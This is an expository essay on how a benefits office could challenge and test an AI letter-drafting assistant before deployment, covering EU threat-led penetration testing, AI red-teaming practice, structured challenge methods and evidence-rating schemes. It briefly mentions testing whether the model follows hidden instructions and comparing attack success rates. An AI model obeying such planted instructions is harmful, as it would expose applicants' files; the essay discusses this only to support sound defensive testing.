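European financial firms face a stricter, legally binding regime. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) gives detailed rules for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate a firm's most likely attackers and work against its live systems. It applies to the most important banks, large payment companies, the biggest exchanges and insurers, and a few others, unless the authority in charge finds the test unjustified.

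The rules separate five roles. A small control team inside the firm runs the test. The blue team, the staff who defend the firm's systems, doesn't know about it. An outside intelligence provider studies who might attack and how, the testers carry out the attacks, and test managers from the authority follow every phase. Keeping the test secret from the blue team has the same purpose as planting errors in caseworkers' ordinary letters without warning.

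A test begins with a charter, which the firm must submit within three months of the authority's notice. The firm's management body and the authority approve the written scope. The control team's leader then picks at least three attack scenarios, at most one of which may be based on a speculative future threat. Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can still test what lies behind a strong barrier. Similarly, if attackers can't get the benefits office's model to follow hidden instructions, the office could let them control the model's requests and check whether the software still blocks access to a stranger's file.

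The rules are particularly good at preventing criteria from being changed mid-test and findings from being forgotten. Once testing has started, the control team's leader and the test managers must both approve any change to the plan, including its targets and timeline. The leader can suspend the test only in exceptional circumstances that threaten data, property or critical services. After the test ends, the testers and the blue team each write a report, then replay the attack together. For every finding, the firm must submit a plan that gives the root cause, the proposed fix, when it should be completed, who is responsible, and the risk of doing nothing. One weakness is that the articles don't require anyone to retest each fix before the authority certifies the test.

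The European Commission lists crashes, damage to critical systems, and lost or disclosed data among the possible consequences of attacking live systems. It requires external testers to carry insurance and to provide at least five references from earlier work.

The American and European regimes cover different parts of the office's problem. Threat-led testing would suit Claim A, but it checks whether an attacker can reach an agreed target, so it would miss an assistant that misstated everyone's entitlement. Bank validators would examine how often the assistant makes such errors and the reasoning behind its design, as Claim B requires, but they would have no particular reason to attack the upload page.

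### When the bosses want the defenders to win

A procedure can have most of these steps and still achieve little. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Some of their counts exclude the first two interviews, which they used to refine their questions. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that started after the software had been built, and four said it happened just before release.

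A serious finding causes more trouble when it comes late. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the blue team, the defenders, had to win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team, working on a weather prediction system, got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that fed it, and the defenders could not fix the flaw. Managers had at first thought that the team's invented weather disasters might make good publicity, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

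Other teams had a clear structure, with a scope, assigned testers and a criterion fixed in advance. At a social media company, four people each checked an AI system against their own list of forbidden words and discussed nothing beyond the lists. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. These teams could complete their work without learning whether the system gave dangerous advice in polite language.

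An engineer at an online shop explained the purpose of such work by saying that her company put shareholders first and aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, since the regulator would go after the least compliant. Ren and colleagues also heard of a manager who told testers to skip any attack already described online, on the assumption that the engineers must have fixed it, which testing could have checked.

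The testers often had little standing. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and in another team all four red-teamers were part-time interns. A signed scope won't give testers like these much influence over senior engineers.

The study can't show how common any of this is, because the sample is small and comes from one country. Participants averaged 26 years old, more than half had under a year's experience, and some were recruited through other participants' recommendations. The word lists also partly reflect Chinese rules on content. But a deadline and money already spent are enough to create pressure to let the defenders win, and both exist in other countries too. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development and more research with users. Starting earlier should reduce the resistance because changes cost less then, but the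 interviews didn't test this.

### What structure costs, and where informal review is better

A European firm that used all the time allowed would take more than a year to get from the authority's notice to its plan for fixes. The benefits office would need far less time, but its register still requires ten attack teams and checks on thousands of letters. Staff also have to write everything down, and the people who know a system best often see the least point in documenting it. Structure can also reduce accuracy, because if the office sets a bad criterion in advance, it will apply that criterion consistently.

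Informal review is quick and inexpensive. A caseworker shown the plan over lunch might say that half of all applicants upload the wrong page, or ask why nobody phones them for the missing documents. Neither remark is about Claims A to D, and a team with a tight scope might never hear it. A tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues learned from a user survey that an elderly person who gets one false weather alert from an AI system is unlikely to trust it again, which he could not have learned by breaking into the sensors.

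It makes sense to hold the informal conversations first and use them to write the claims. For a small, easily reversed change, such as a new greeting in the letters, they may be all the review the office needs. A larger challenge can set aside some of the testers' time for anything they find worrying and let them record findings outside its scope. The rule that every finding gets a disposition should apply to those findings too.

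A challenge is likely to become a formality when everybody knows that its findings can't change the outcome. The 2011 bank guidance suggests checking for cases where a challenge changed something. If three reviews in a row have changed nothing, the challengers probably lack time, skill or influence, although the systems may be excellent. A yearly quota of changes would be a mistake because people would meet it with trivial findings.

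The office could also test its own procedure. With the director's agreement, somebody could plant a serious flaw in the written proposal, such as an error rate taken from the wrong test, without telling the challengers or managers involved. If the challengers miss it, they need more time or different skills. If they report it but the summary that reaches the director leaves it out, the office needs to fix its reporting rather than find better challengers.

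## Which methods of challenge improve judgement?

A signed scope can make it a caseworker's job to contest the benefits office's plan, but it doesn't specify how she should do it. Armies, intelligence agencies and business schools have developed set procedures for this, called challenge disciplines. Many of the experiments on these procedures measured something other than judgement, though supporters usually credit the procedures with improving it.

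Suppose the office's managers hold a meeting at which they imagine that the assistant has failed. They think of 20 reasons for the failure, compared with 15 in an ordinary meeting, and the director's confidence in the plan falls from 90% to 60%. These changes may not have made anybody's judgement more accurate. The five extra reasons could all be wrong, and if the plan was sound, the director was closer to the truth before the meeting.

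### What each method asks people to do

In devil's advocacy, one person argues that a finished plan will fail and explains why. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) recommends it as a remedy for overconfidence. The advocate should preferably be someone who had little part in writing the plan, and the role should rotate. The ministry also warns against treating the exercise as a formality. If nobody takes the advocate seriously, the planners may end up more confident, because the plan seems to have survived a test.

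Dialectical inquiry requires the challenger to offer a rival plan as well, usually based on opposite assumptions, and the group then debates the two plans. This counters the habit of judging a proposal without comparing it to anything. At the benefits office, a devil's advocate might argue that the assistant will make too many mistakes, while the challenger in a dialectical inquiry might propose spending the money on staff who phone applicants for missing documents.

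A premortem is meant to counter optimism about a plan. The group assumes that the plan has failed spectacularly, defines what that failure looks like, and names a few immediate causes. It then traces each cause back, step by step, to a decision in the plan. For example, the group might imagine that the city has withdrawn the assistant because hundreds of families received too little money. The letters quoted an old benefit rate because nobody had updated the assistant's instructions in April, and nobody had updated them because the plan didn't make that anyone's job. The office can assign that job before launch.

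The key assumptions check looks for beliefs so familiar that nobody notices them. Reviewers highlight what the written plan takes for granted, including assumptions introduced by phrases such as "typically" or "experience has shown". In the ministry's fuller version, they also ask what evidence supports each assumption, when it might fail and how that would affect the plan, then rate it supported, caveated or unsupported. The office could usefully start with the statement "Caseworkers generally read every letter".

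Analysis of competing hypotheses is a method for choosing between explanations. The group lists mutually exclusive explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, including evidence that should exist but doesn't. The group marks each cell with a tick if the evidence fits the explanation and a cross if it conflicts. The explanation with the fewest crosses is the most likely to be right. The method counts crosses rather than ticks because people tend to collect evidence for a favourite explanation without noticing that the same evidence fits the others equally well. For example, caseworkers might complain about tedious drafting whether or not drafting slowed the letters.

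In the last method, two competing teams work separately on the same information and then argue their cases, ideally before judges who belong to neither team. It is meant for organisations where one reading of the evidence has displaced another. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual of 12 techniques for intelligence analysts, includes a version.

### The claim that premortems work 30% better

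The UK Ministry of Defence calls the premortem "very effective" at identifying problems, but cites no test of it. Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised the method, cited one study in an influential 2007 article, and the study's 30% figure has become the usual argument for premortems.

Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. They didn't assess the quality of the reasons. Klein's article describes the result as an improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly, which the study can't support. Collins compares the finding with Klein's description in *The premortem*. The extra reasons are useful only if some of them are true and somebody acts on them.

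In a later test of the premortem, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others used a different method, such as an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan the most. That is useful if people start out overconfident, as planners often do, but the experiment can't show whether the participants' lower confidence was more accurate.

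Gandhi (2021) reports a larger set of experiments, comprising a pilot and three preregistered studies (their designs were set in advance), with 2,345 participants in all. Participants did a premortem on an outcome that mattered to them, imagined a success, imagined the outcome with no hint of how it would turn out, or did no exercise. The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining a success. But it also made people more inclined to attribute outcomes to things outside their control, such as bad luck, and it did not affect whether they acted to improve their results.

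The ministry's procedure may partly prevent this, because it requires planners to trace every chain of causes back to a decision they control. If they write "The supplier let us down", for example, they have to continue until they reach something like "We signed a contract that lets the supplier change the model without notice".

### Does the critic have to mean it?

Devil's advocacy is convenient because it doesn't require finding someone who disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is sceptical of this convenience, and in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) she describes a wish to copy the stimulating effects of dissent without the conflict and dislike it brings.

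In 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose known opinion matched the assigned position, one whose known opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, even the advocate who agreed with the assigned position, at stimulating solutions, judged by their number and quality. Perhaps people discount an argument when they know that someone was assigned to make it. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate had mostly prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed.

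*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a similar result with 201 employees and managers, who are more like an office's reviewers than the usual student participants are. They worked in groups of three, in which either everyone initially favoured the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement prevented this better than devil's advocacy did. But this result is about how people search for information, and a fairer search doesn't guarantee a better decision.

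In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) used a task with a right answer. Groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But each student's sheet listed only some of these points, with three good and three bad for the best candidate and four good and two bad for each of the others. To find the best candidate, the students usually had to combine what they knew.

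All 19 groups whose members had received the full information chose correctly. The rest, whose members had only their own sheets, did much worse:

| Members' first choices | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

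Disagreement seems to have helped even when everybody was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the others, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. One unanimous group mentioned none of it, because its members stopped once they had compared their preferences and found that they agreed.

The benefit of disagreement alone is rather uncertain. If disagreement had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 7% and 26% would still occur by chance about 4% of the time. An earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no benefit, although its set-up didn't reliably produce disagreement. In the middle row, 34 of the 46 groups still chose the wrong candidate. Having a member who was right made a bigger difference than having members who disagreed.

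Someone in the office may already disagree, but will stay quiet if the director speaks first. The Ministry of Defence recommends that people write down their ideas before a discussion, that everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and that senior people speak last. These steps take very little effort and may reveal a real disagreement, so it makes sense to try them before assigning anyone to pretend to disagree.

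### Is assigned dissent better than none?

Assigning a devil's advocate probably improves judgement, though the evidence is old and somewhat artificial. Charles Schwenk pooled the early experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, which De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise as finding that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who didn't. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, since a devil's advocate can be better than no dissenter but worse than someone who really disagrees.

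Schweiger points out that much of the research comparing devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry used a laboratory task in which people learn to predict an outcome from several clues. That makes accuracy easy to score, but it isn't much like reviewing a plan. The findings were also inconsistent, and the order in which participants received the material may have affected the results. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) add that such techniques also structure the discussion, so some of the benefit attributed to dissent may come from that structure.

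The choice between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry matters less than their proponents suggest. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer. With so few groups, the study gives reason to expect that devil's advocacy takes time, but supports little beyond that.

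De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of teams and found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse. The studies were mostly correlational, so poor performance may have caused some of the disagreement. Still, the office has no reason to maximise disagreement for its own sake.

### Competing hypotheses, tested on analysts

Intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques long before they had good evidence that they worked. RAND found that US agencies strongly encouraged analysts to use them but had made little effort to learn whether they improved analysis.

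Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use analysis of competing hypotheses or to work as they liked, on a problem for which the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. The analysts who used the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that the method reduced their bias towards a favoured hypothesis was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

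Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018) had also compared analysts newly trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. The researchers did improve accuracy with simple statistics. When they adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that those for rival hypotheses added up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

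One possible reason the method didn't improve accuracy is that it counts the pieces of evidence against each explanation but takes little account of their strength. Suppose the office wants to know whether slow drafting or missing documents cause its delays. Two pieces of evidence are each twice as likely if drafting is the cause, and a third is 25 times as likely if missing documents are. "Missing documents" gets two crosses and "slow drafting" gets one, so the method favours slow drafting because it has fewer crosses. But if the three pieces are independent, together they favour missing documents by 25 to 4, or about 6 to 1. The Ministry of Defence allows a double cross for especially damaging evidence, but here that would only produce a tie.

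The table can still help the office decide what to find out next. Evidence that gets a tick in every column can't distinguish between the columns, and an empty row may point to a test that nobody has thought of. For the final probabilities, the office should have several people make separate estimates and then average them.

### Team B and the Soviet Union

The most famous use of competing teams was in 1976. Critics of the CIA, including members of the president's intelligence advisory board, believed the agency was underestimating the Soviet threat. George H. W. Bush, then its director, let panels of outsiders examine the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. One panel covered missile accuracy and another covered air defence. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, chaired the third, which covered Soviet strategic objectives and is what most people mean by "Team B".

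Pipes's panel concluded that the CIA's analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. The panel believed those leaders sought superiority and the ability to fight and win such a war. This criticism is a good example of a key assumptions check, but the panel's own forecasts were much less impressive. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without relying on sound, yet suggested that they might have deployed such a system anyway. Analysts can't learn from the evidence if they treat both finding a weapon and failing to find it as signs that it exists.

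Anne Hessing Cahn, a historian of the exercise, argued in 1993 that the panel had been wrong about nearly every weapon it examined. Pipes maintained that the panel's subject was Soviet intentions and that it had judged those correctly. The dispute is hard to settle because intentions, unlike bombers, can't be counted.

The design had an obvious flaw. By the panel's own account, its members were known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies' consensus. No third team argued that the CIA was overestimating the threat, and no neutral judges decided between the first two. The participants were certainly sincere, so sincere dissent isn't enough to make an exercise accurate. The exercise shows why an office shouldn't let a project's keenest opponents pick the whole challenge team, though one case can't show whether competing teams usually help.

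### Would the results hold for an AI review?

None of these experiments asked anyone to review an AI deployment, and the newest, Gandhi's, is from 2021. The pilot-selection task is perhaps the closest to the office's situation. The IT manager knows what the software allows, the head of policy knows the benefit rules, and caseworkers know which letters people skim, so they may see the case against the assistant only when they pool what they know. But the students knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that finding that candidate would enter them in a prize draw. The office's reviewers can't assume that one option is clearly best or that they will be rewarded for finding it, and some of their careers may depend on the answer.

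Like the reviewers, the intelligence analysts are professionals who judge incomplete evidence. Their results are a good reason not to assume that experts will benefit from a method just because they were trained in it. However, the office can test whether its software opens the wrong file, while analysts usually can't test whether a foreign government is bluffing. Extra objections are therefore more useful to the office than they were in most of the experiments, provided they are easy to check.

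A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give many panels the same deployment proposal with a serious flaw planted in it, randomly assign each panel a method of challenge, and count how many panels found the flaw and how many raised false alarms. If 40% of panels found the flaw with one method and 60% with another, a study would need about 97 panels per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single office could run a study that large, but a university or a government institute could.

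### Matching the method to the claim

Until somebody runs such a test, the choice has to depend mainly on what each procedure makes people do:

| Claim | Method | What the office would do |
|---|---|---|
| A: a skilled team with a week is unlikely to obtain another person's file | Key assumptions check | List what has to be true of the software, then tell the attackers to go after those points |
| B: fewer than 1 letter in 1,000 is wrong | Key assumptions check, applied to the test | Ask whether the checkers notice errors and whether the test files resemble real ones |
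| C: the new version resists attack better | Competing hypotheses | List other explanations for the gap between 12% and 4%, such as easier prompts or a different judge, and find evidence that separates them |
| D: caseworkers catch at least 80% of wrong letters | Premortem | Imagine that a wrong letter went out with a caseworker's approval, and work back to the decision that made this likely |
| The office needs the assistant at all | Dialectical inquiry | Give someone who sincerely doubts it the time to work out a rival plan |

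For Claims A to D, these methods can only improve the tests, because discussion can't establish how many letters are wrong. Argument is more useful for deciding whether the office needs the assistant, since that is partly a matter of priorities. Competing teams would also suit that question if the staff were already split into two camps, but they would cost more and need neutral judges. If nobody doubts the plan, the office can fall back on devil's advocacy, with an advocate from outside the project and a written answer to each objection.

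## How can labels show the strength of the evidence for a claim?

The benefits office now has several results that are hard to compare. Five hired teams failed to obtain another applicant's file, 3,000 checked letters contained no wrong entitlement, two attack success rates came from different tests, and caseworkers caught 31 of 40 planted errors. The director may read only one page about them. An evidence label is a short rating, by stated criteria, of how well the evidence supports a claim, and it can help the director see which claims are supported by good tests.

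Many organisations label claims with traffic-light colours, but one colour can stand for different problems. An amber label can mean that the claim is probably false, that nobody has tested it properly, or that it is probably true but would be disastrous if wrong. The first problem calls for fixing the system, the second for a better test, and the third for a safeguard. A useful label therefore rates separately how likely the claim is to be true, how good the evidence is, and how bad an error would be.

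People easily confuse likelihood with the quality of the evidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and the evidence for that number is excellent. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50% chance of winning, with almost no evidence. One more toss wouldn't change the estimate for the coin, but news of an injured goalkeeper would change the estimate for the match.

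### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

American intelligence analysts have to treat these as separate matters. Their rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies. An analyst who expresses likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms, each with fixed percentages:

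| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level describes the basis for a judgement, such as the amount and quality of the source material and how well the analyst understands the topic. ODNI's directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Senior officials had trouble with such sentences, according to the National Intelligence University. The directive also tells analysts to explain what makes them uncertain, state the assumptions a conclusion depends on, and name developments that would change their minds.

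However, ICD 203 doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies filled the gap in different ways. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. "Moderate confidence" can therefore mean different things at different agencies. Readers may also take it to mean how sure the analyst feels. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* warns that analysts keep feeling surer as they get more information, even after it stops making them more accurate. Someone who has read a thousand transcripts of an AI system behaving well could easily become overconfident in the same way.

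The probability and confidence scales also can't be entirely independent. "A 99% chance, with low confidence" hardly makes sense, because someone who distrusts the evidence should give a less extreme number. Irwin and Mandel (2023) found that both analysts and laypeople treat probability and confidence as related. An office can still report them on separate lines, but it should question any pair that seems inconsistent.

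### Source and content in the Admiralty code

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO uses it to rate raw reports. A letter rates the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). A number rates the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean the rater can't judge.

NATO rules reproduced by ETURWG, a working group on representing uncertainty, require raters to judge the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information. A report from a usually reliable source that flatly contradicts earlier information is coded B5. The code also distinguishes a new source (F) from a bad one (E). AI test summaries similarly need to distinguish claims that nobody has tested from claims that did badly in a test.

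Raters find it difficult to keep the two judgements separate. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) found that they mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Readers also struggle to use the codes consistently. Samet (1975) gave US army captains reports with different codes, asked them which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, and then had them assign a probability to each code. In a third of cases, a captain's probabilities did not support his earlier choice.

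Readers may rank the same two reports differently depending on what they are asked. When 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated combinations of codes, they considered A5 information (the best source, the least credible content) more trustworthy than E1 information (the worst source, the most credible content), but they considered E1 slightly more likely to be accurate. A supplier's security test that a university has since confirmed is a bit like an E1 report, because the supplier has an interest in the result but the result has held up. A single combined grade would not show both the supplier's interest and the university's confirmation.

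### GRADE's four levels

Medicine has the most developed system. GRADE, which more than 100 organisations have endorsed, rates a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that raters do this for each outcome separately, because the same trials may provide good evidence about pain and poor evidence about survival. Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies start at low, because the patients who chose a treatment may have differed from the others all along. Raters can then take off one or two levels for each of five reasons, all of which have close equivalents in AI testing:

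| Reason to rate down | In medicine | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The design or conduct of a trial pushes its result one way | The judge makes more mistakes on one version's replies |
| Imprecision | The right decision differs between the two ends of the confidence interval | Caseworkers' catch rate could be 62% or 89%, and the pass mark is 80% |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree | Two red teams report very different success rates |
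| Indirectness | The patients, treatment or outcome differ from the ones that matter | The test uses clean scans, and applicants send photographs |
| Publication bias | Unwelcome studies stay in a drawer | The supplier shows only the tests that went well |

More rarely, raters can raise the rating of evidence if the effect is very large, if a bigger dose has a bigger effect, or if the remaining differences between the patients would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

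The starting level has sensible exceptions. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of over 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. The study had no control group, so its evidence would normally start at very low certainty. But the paper rates the figures for bleeding (1.64 per 1,000) and perforation (0.85 per 1,000) as high-certainty evidence, because people who haven't had the procedure almost never have either in a given month. Similarly, the office needs no comparison group to know that a leaked file is a failure. Claim C does need a comparison, because it says that one version is better than another.

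The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as how sure raters are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Raters therefore have to choose the threshold first, and *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a separate step. The choice can change the rating, since the office's 3,000 letters can be good evidence that fewer than 1 letter in 200 is wrong but poor evidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 is.

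GRADE also rates the evidence separately from the recommendation. The strength of a recommendation depends partly on the evidence, but also on the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value and what the treatment costs.

Its standard wording is less suitable for borrowing. In *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a treatment "reduces" a risk if the certainty of the evidence is high, "probably" reduces it if the certainty is moderate, and "may" reduce it if the certainty is low. In ICD 203, "probable" means a likelihood of 55–80%. An office that copied both systems would be using the same term for the certainty of evidence and the likelihood of an event.

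### Do raters agree, and do readers understand?

Written rules seem to make raters agree more. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) had 10 students and 15 experts from the GRADE working group rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first on overall impression and then by GRADE's steps. On overall impression, the experts agreed no better than the students, with scores of 0.27 and 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With GRADE's steps, agreement rose to 0.72 among the experts and 0.66 among the students.

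The gain may be smaller than it looks. Everyone used GRADE second, so part of the gain could come from reviewing the same evidence again, and some of the researchers had helped to develop GRADE. Agreement also rose with the number of raters, to between 0.79 and 0.84 for four. The pattern of the increase suggests that these figures describe averages over several raters, in which case the figure for a single rater would be only about 0.5.

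That would fit the weaker agreement found in ordinary practice. In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues had pairs of experienced reviewers apply GRADE to three of their own reviews. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the overall rating, kappa was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. They couldn't calculate it for the third, but the two reviewers gave the same rating 58% of the time.

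The reasons raters disagreed are useful to anyone designing labels. In two of the reviews, raters agreed well on whether studies were consistent (0.84 and 0.79), where they often had a statistic and rough cut-offs to use. On precision, kappa never exceeded 0.21, partly because many medical fields have no accepted figure for how large an effect must be to matter. Some reviewers also reserved "very low" for outcomes with no evidence at all, while others didn't. Guyatt (2025) also acknowledges in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that GRADE's guidance had become outdated and badly organised over 20 years of papers.

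*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* reports that ratings based on ICD 203, the intelligence standards, were at least fairly reliable and that training might substantially improve agreement between raters. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound*, asks whether ODNI's scale for rating reports against these standards is valid and efficient. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the ratings were right, since all the raters could overlook the same flaw.

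David Budescu and colleagues tested how people understand likelihood words in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also have fixed percentages. In their 2014 study, which covered 24 countries, readers took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the percentages next to the words reduced the gap. The Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its main intelligence product lines in January 1976, according to a CIA article. The office should write "very likely (80–95%)" in the text, since most readers will not see a table of definitions at the back.

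### Confidence in a whole safety case

A safety case contains many claims, and small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this doubt. They distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. If a forecaster predicts sunshine, for example, the prediction is the claim, and a record of such forecasts coming true 19 times in 20 shows how much confidence it deserves. A developer can choose between a bold claim that it can only partly support ("this poses no cyber risk") and a modest one that it can support better ("the chance of damage above X is at most Y").

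Barrett and colleagues worked on part of an argument that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent and each has probability q, the probability that all seven hold is q^7. An overall probability of 95% therefore requires q to be about 99.3%, while 95% for each component gives only about 70% overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% on judgements about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case would have many more components. They note that an argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim might do better.

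The office's case depends on Claims A, B and D. Claim C only helps the office choose between versions. If the director considers each of the three essential claims 80% likely, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Without assuming independence, she can only say that the chance is between 40% and 80%. It is at least 40% because each claim has a 20% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 60%. It is at most 80% because the case can't be more likely than its least likely essential claim.

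Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers. One of their solutions replaces a panel of experts who estimate probabilities with language models. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. They conclude that trying to quantify confidence improves a safety case even when the numbers are doubtful. They prefer pictures to text for executives.

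### An illustrative scheme with four levels

Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines on how AI developers should assess confidence, although outside reviewers such as METR give their own ratings. The scheme below is only an illustration, and nobody has tested whether raters using it would agree. The GRADE Working Group discourages modified versions of its system, so an office that borrows some of its ideas shouldn't call the result GRADE.

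The rater considers five criteria:

- Directness: the test measured what the claim is about, and not a stand-in for it.
- Reproduction: somebody repeated the test from the start and got the same answer.
- Ability to detect the flaw: a positive control or a calculation shows that the test would probably have found the flaw.
- Independence: the tester neither built the system nor answers for the project.
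- Match to the conditions of use: the version, inputs, tools, staff and time pressure were like those in service.

Each of the five criteria is rated as met, partly met or not met, and anything that nobody recorded counts as not met. The evidence is labelled "strong" if all five criteria are met, "weak" if any is not met, and "moderate" otherwise. If no test bears on the claim, the label is "untested".

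The office can apply the same levels to evidence against a claim. When a test finds a failure, the rater should ask whether the test could have raised a false alarm, since its ability to detect the flaw is no longer in doubt.

Basing the label on the worst rating is harsh, because a test with one serious weakness gets the same label as a test with five. The office should therefore print the five ratings next to the label. A points system would be gentler, but a high score for the tester's independence could then offset a low score for a test that was incapable of finding the flaw.

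### The labels for Claims A to D

These ratings apply to the results so far, assuming that outsiders attacked the assistant to test Claim A and that office staff from outside the project ran the other tests.

| | A: a skilled team with a week is unlikely to obtain another person's file | B: fewer than 1 letter in 1,000 is wrong | C: the new version resists attack better | D: caseworkers catch at least 80% of wrong letters |
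|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | Met | Met | Not met | Partly |
| Reproduction | Met | Partly | Not met | Not met |
| Ability to detect the flaw | Partly | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Independence | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Match to the conditions of use | Partly | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Label | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak |

For Claim A, five teams started from scratch and all failed, but the positive control had no safeguards and only five teams attacked it. To raise the label to strong, the office would need more control campaigns against a copy with one planted fault, and attacks on a full copy of the live system. The word "unlikely" should also have a number beside it. Five failures are consistent with a campaign success rate of up to 45%, the top of the range that ICD 203 gives for "unlikely".

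The evidence for Claim B is weak even though nobody found a wrong letter, because 3,000 letters are too few when errors can occur together. To earn a stronger label, the office would need 6,000 to 10,000 letters with no errors found, case files that resemble real ones, and some planted errors to measure how many the checkers miss. It could also make the more modest claim that fewer than 1 letter in 200 is wrong. The test was large enough for that claim, but the evidence would still be labelled weak until somebody compared the test files with real ones.

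Claim C is supported by two success rates but no comparison. To give the claim a stronger label, the office would have to run the comparison described in its claims register, and a second team would then have to find the same difference.

Claim D needs the larger trial, with 100 errors planted in ordinary work. If caseworkers caught 60, the label would rise because the office would have much better evidence, but that evidence would show that Claim D is false. The label rates the strength of the evidence, so a higher one isn't necessarily good news for a project manager.

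The challengers' additional claim, that drafting is what makes the letters slow, is untested until somebody reads the dates on the old cases.

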